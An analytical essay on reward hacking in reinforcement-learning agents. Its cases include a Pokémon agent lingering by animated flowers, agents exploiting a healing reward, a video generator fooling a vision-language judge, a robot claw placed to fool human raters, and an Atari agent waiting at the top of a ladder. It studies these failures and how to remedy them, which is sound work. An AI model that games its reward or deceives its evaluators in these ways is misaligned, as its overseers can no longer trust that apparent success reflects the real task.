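Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions. In one of them, Peter Whidden describes an early agent that he trained to play the GameBoy game *Pokémon Red*. The player walks between towns, catches creatures and uses them to battle other trainers. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats its first gym leader, a kind of boss. Whidden wanted it to explore in the meantime, so he rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar screens. At every step, his program did the following:

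1. It shrank the current screen to a lower resolution.
2. It searched a store of earlier screens for the closest matches.
3. If a stored screen was within a set distance of the current one, the agent earned nothing.
4. Otherwise, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the store.

Rewarding the agent for new screens worked well at first, and it soon left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. But then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Each new combination of animation and character positions counted as a new screen, so the agent kept earning rewards without going any further.

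An agent can earn at most one such reward per step, so walking steadily through new territory would have earned as much as standing near the flowers. However, an agent that is still learning tends to wander back over familiar ground, which earns nothing, whereas it needs no skill to earn rewards by standing near the flowers. A single spot can also keep producing new screens for a long time. If the water and flowers had eight combined phases and three characters could each stand on any of 20 tiles, the spot could produce up to 8 × 20³ = 64,000 different screens.

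Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. To see why this helps, suppose that each shrunken screen has 1,440 pixels and the program counts how many of them differ from the closest stored screen:

| What has changed | Pixels that differ | New at a threshold of 15? | New at a threshold of 100? |
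|---|---|---|---|
| The flowers have moved | 20 | yes | no |
| The flowers and two characters have moved | 80 | yes | no |
| The agent has entered a new street | 600 | yes | yes |
| The agent has entered a second shop that looks like the first | 60 | yes | no |

The higher threshold works because the animations happen to be small. It would miss the second shop, even though that is a new place, and it would fail in a game where falling rain changed the whole screen.

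Whidden's account does not give the threshold, the agent's rewards or the number of runs. It still shows that this failure happens and how it comes about, since raising the threshold was enough to get the agent moving again. We can't infer from it how often novelty rewards fail, because Dharna and colleagues chose accounts that were surprising, and a researcher whose agent had simply explored the map would have had nothing surprising to report.

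### The noisy TV problem

Dharna and colleagues call the flowers a classic instance of the "noisy TV" problem. In the usual illustration, an agent in a maze earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, which encourages it to enter unexplored corridors. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the picture, so it stops exploring and watches the television.

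Whidden's reward compared screens instead of predicting them, so a short looping animation would have run out of new frames, but the walking characters created many more. The case also fits the definition of an appearance confound, because an unfamiliar screen indoors usually meant that the agent had made progress towards the exit, while outdoors it could just mean that a flower had moved.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animations, and an agent that observes raw pixels. The third condition matters less than they suggest, because an agent that saw only its map coordinates could still have learned that one corner of town gave high rewards, as long as those rewards were computed from the screen. They also warn that rewarding novelty in a more abstract description of the scene may only recreate the problem in another form. For example,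 an agent rewarded for hearing new sentences might stand beside a character who speaks random lines.

Dangerous objects, like noise, can distract agents. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case, known as "dancing with skulls", in which agents stayed close to such objects because these situations were rare and therefore earned a novelty reward. A skull, unlike a flower, matters to the game because it can kill the player, but staying beside it is no better a strategy than staying beside a flower.

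### Later Pokémon agents

More recent *Pokémon Red* agents still take the screen as input, but their rewards are not computed from it. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, based every reward on the game's internal state. The agent earned 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 0.005 points for each map coordinate it had not yet visited in that episode. It also earned points for its creatures' levels and for health they regained. Watching a moving flower earned no exploration reward because the animation did not change the agent's coordinates.

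The balance between these rewards still mattered. With the values above, 400 new coordinates were worth as much as one event. Without the exploration reward, agents hardly got beyond the starting town. When the researchers made it ten times larger, so that 40 coordinates were worth one event, agents rarely beat the first gym leader. They avoided battles and menus to save their steps for walking.

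The healing reward caused a different problem, because restoring one creature from zero to full health earned 2.5 points, more than an event did, and the agent lost nothing when the creature was hurt again. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur got past the first gym leader in 94 per cent of episodes but never reached the next city. Pleines and colleagues attribute this failure to agents exploiting the healing reward. Dharna and colleagues report similar behaviour in *StarCraft II*, where agents rewarded for damaging enemies let the enemies' shields recover in order to damage them again.

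In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) read the player's position, map number and other facts directly from the game's memory. In preliminary experiments, agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. The researchers added penalties for returning to the same tile and repeating the same actions, and the share of episodes with such loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. Some fall was to be expected because the penalties targeted almost the same behaviour that the researchers counted as a loop. They do not report how much the penalties improved success at the tasks.

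| Agent | Source of the exploration reward | What the agent exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Whidden's early agent | screen pixels | animated water, flowers and characters |
| Pleines and colleagues | map coordinates in the game's state | the separate healing reward |
| Mudireddy and Patibandla | position and map number in memory | rewards for pacing back and forth |

Calculating rewards from the game's state removed the artwork as a cause of failure, but agents still collected the same reward repeatedly. For future work, Pleines and colleagues suggest curiosity rewards and similar exploration methods. If researchers calculated these from the screen, agents could again earn rewards from animations.

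### Convincing pictures of success

Liu and colleagues trained a maze-video generator on scores from a vision-language judge, which gave high scores to videos showing confident movement along wrong paths. The training made the generator much worse at solving mazes. In ordinary mazes, the share of its videos with exactly correct paths fell from 33.3 to 11.1 per cent. The share that reached the goal by any route also fell, from 76.4 to 55.6 per cent. In one example, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches and wrote that it had none.

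A simple reward that was positive only when the whole path was correct raised the share of exact solutions to 58.3 per cent. The full path-checking reward raised it to 61.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from checking the path at all. The judge was a fairly small model, with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might have been harder to fool.

This experiment trained a video generator rather than a game-playing agent, so the ball could move wherever the generator drew it. An agent could still go confidently down the wrong corridor, but only by moves that the game allows. The result is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the judge, but weaker evidence that an agent would find and exploit it.

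Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 robot experiment that is closer to a player's situation, because the robot could only move its claw. People watched the robot through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

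### A vision-language reward that did not collapse

Not every agent exploits such a reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on simulated Android phones. The agents never received the true reward during training, but the researchers recorded it for comparison.

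As the agents earned more of the vision-language reward, their true reward rose. A steady gap remained between the two, which the researchers attributed to the model's errors. Within their training budget, they never saw the true reward fall while the vision-language reward kept rising. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded play more accurately, and their rewards produced better agents.

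The design of the reward may have helped. It came from CLIP-style models, but Baumli and colleagues did not use the similarity between picture and goal directly. They compared the similarity to the agent's goal, s, with the similarities to all the goals in a list:

p = exp(s / τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the differences count. If p was above a threshold, the agent earned a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise it earned 0.

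Suppose two goals have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, and τ is 0.05. Then p is 0.73. If sharper artwork raised both similarities by 0.10, p would still be 0.73, but a reward equal to the plain similarity would rise by a third. Comparing the goals therefore removes any visual effect that raises every goal's score equally, but not effects that favour one goal, such as a poster of a mug when the agent's task is to find a mug.

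Because the episode ended after a success, the agent also could not stay in one place and earn the reward again. The goals were unusually easy to check from an image. For example, an open calculator on the screen shows that the agent has completed the task of opening it. A strong position in a strategy game is much harder to recognise by looking.

The published comparison sets the model's reward during training against the true reward on goals held out for testing. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from agents struggling with unfamiliar goals rather than from the model scoring images incorrectly.

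### The top of the ladder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw true scores collapse in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their reward networks learned from choices between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. For each of nine Atari games, they froze the network from the best run, so that it stopped learning, and used it to train a new agent. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward networks had kept learning. In the plotted runs, the predicted reward rose dramatically as the game score fell. The networks could not have been using the displayed score, because the researchers had covered it with a black background.

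The *Montezuma's Revenge* agent stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. The *Pokémon* agent similarly stayed beside the flowers, but that spot was no better than most others in town, while the top of the ladder was valuable because it was close to the key.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. If Whidden had stopped the town's animations, his agent would have gained nothing by staying. Redrawing the ladder as a rope and retraining the reward network would probably change nothing, since the top of the rope would still be close to the key. The remedy there is to change how the agent earns the reward. In a game with a true reward, potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to wait.

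Marklund and colleagues think that in the ladder case, the network treated a position's future value as an immediate reward. That may be right, but human foresight probably was not the cause, because in most of the experiments a program chose between clips by the game's own points, without considering what might happen next. The length of the clips could also explain what the network did. Suppose a 25-step clip shows the agent climbing the ladder and taking the key, which is worth 1 point. A network that gives 0.04 to every frame and one that gives 1 to only the final frame both predict the correct total. But under the first network, an agent that waits at the top for 1,000 steps earns 40 points. Training on enough clips that end before the agent takes the key can correct this.

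Ibarz and colleagues note that agents could exploit badly timed rewards. They found no lasting exploitation when the reward network and the agent trained together, because new clips of the unwanted behaviour soon received unfavourable labels. Human labels were not always better than the program's. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, annotators marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive.

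*Private Eye* is harder to classify. The agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the network rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect, and they treat this as a separate problem. Testing the network on frames with the suspect removed would show whether the network was responding to the suspect or only to a figure moving below a window.

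### Exploration rewards over repeated runs

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues studied exploration rewards more systematically, with ten training runs for each combination of reward and map. They used MiniGrid maps and compared agents that received only the game's reward with agents that also received one of three others:

- a state-count reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state, so that the fourth visit earns half as much as the first
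- an entropy reward for keeping the choice of actions varied
- a curiosity reward based on a network's prediction errors

They also tested each of the three with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction related to potential-based shaping and designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The agents received a small grid of codes instead of a picture, so artwork did not affect the results.

The added rewards often helped. On an 8-by-8 map with a key and a locked door, agents without these rewards failed in two of ten runs, while those with the state-count or curiosity reward learned sooner and more reliably. But on a map with four rooms, all three rewards lowered the average return. The researchers suggest that the rewards distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

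To measure changes in behaviour, the researchers compared how much time agents spent on each square with and without an added reward. They summed the differences, giving a number from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for no overlap. An agent that divides its time 60–40 between two squares, compared with one that divides it 50–50, has a score of 0.2. The table gives the scores before and after the correction:

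| Added reward | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the ordinary agents in only five of the 12 cases. This does not contradict the theory, since training may have stopped before the agents found the best policy. The ordinary agents were also an imperfect standard. Some failed, and in the empty room they sometimes strayed from the best route, so behaving differently from them could be an improvement. The study does not report how much two ordinary agents differ from each other, so it is hard to tell how much of each score is due to chance.

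Success rates are a more direct measure, but the results were mixed. On the two-door map, state-count agents learned the task in all ten runs without GRM but in only seven with it. On a larger, 16-by-16 version of the key-and-door map, they learned it in four runs without GRM and six with it, and no other type of agent learned it.
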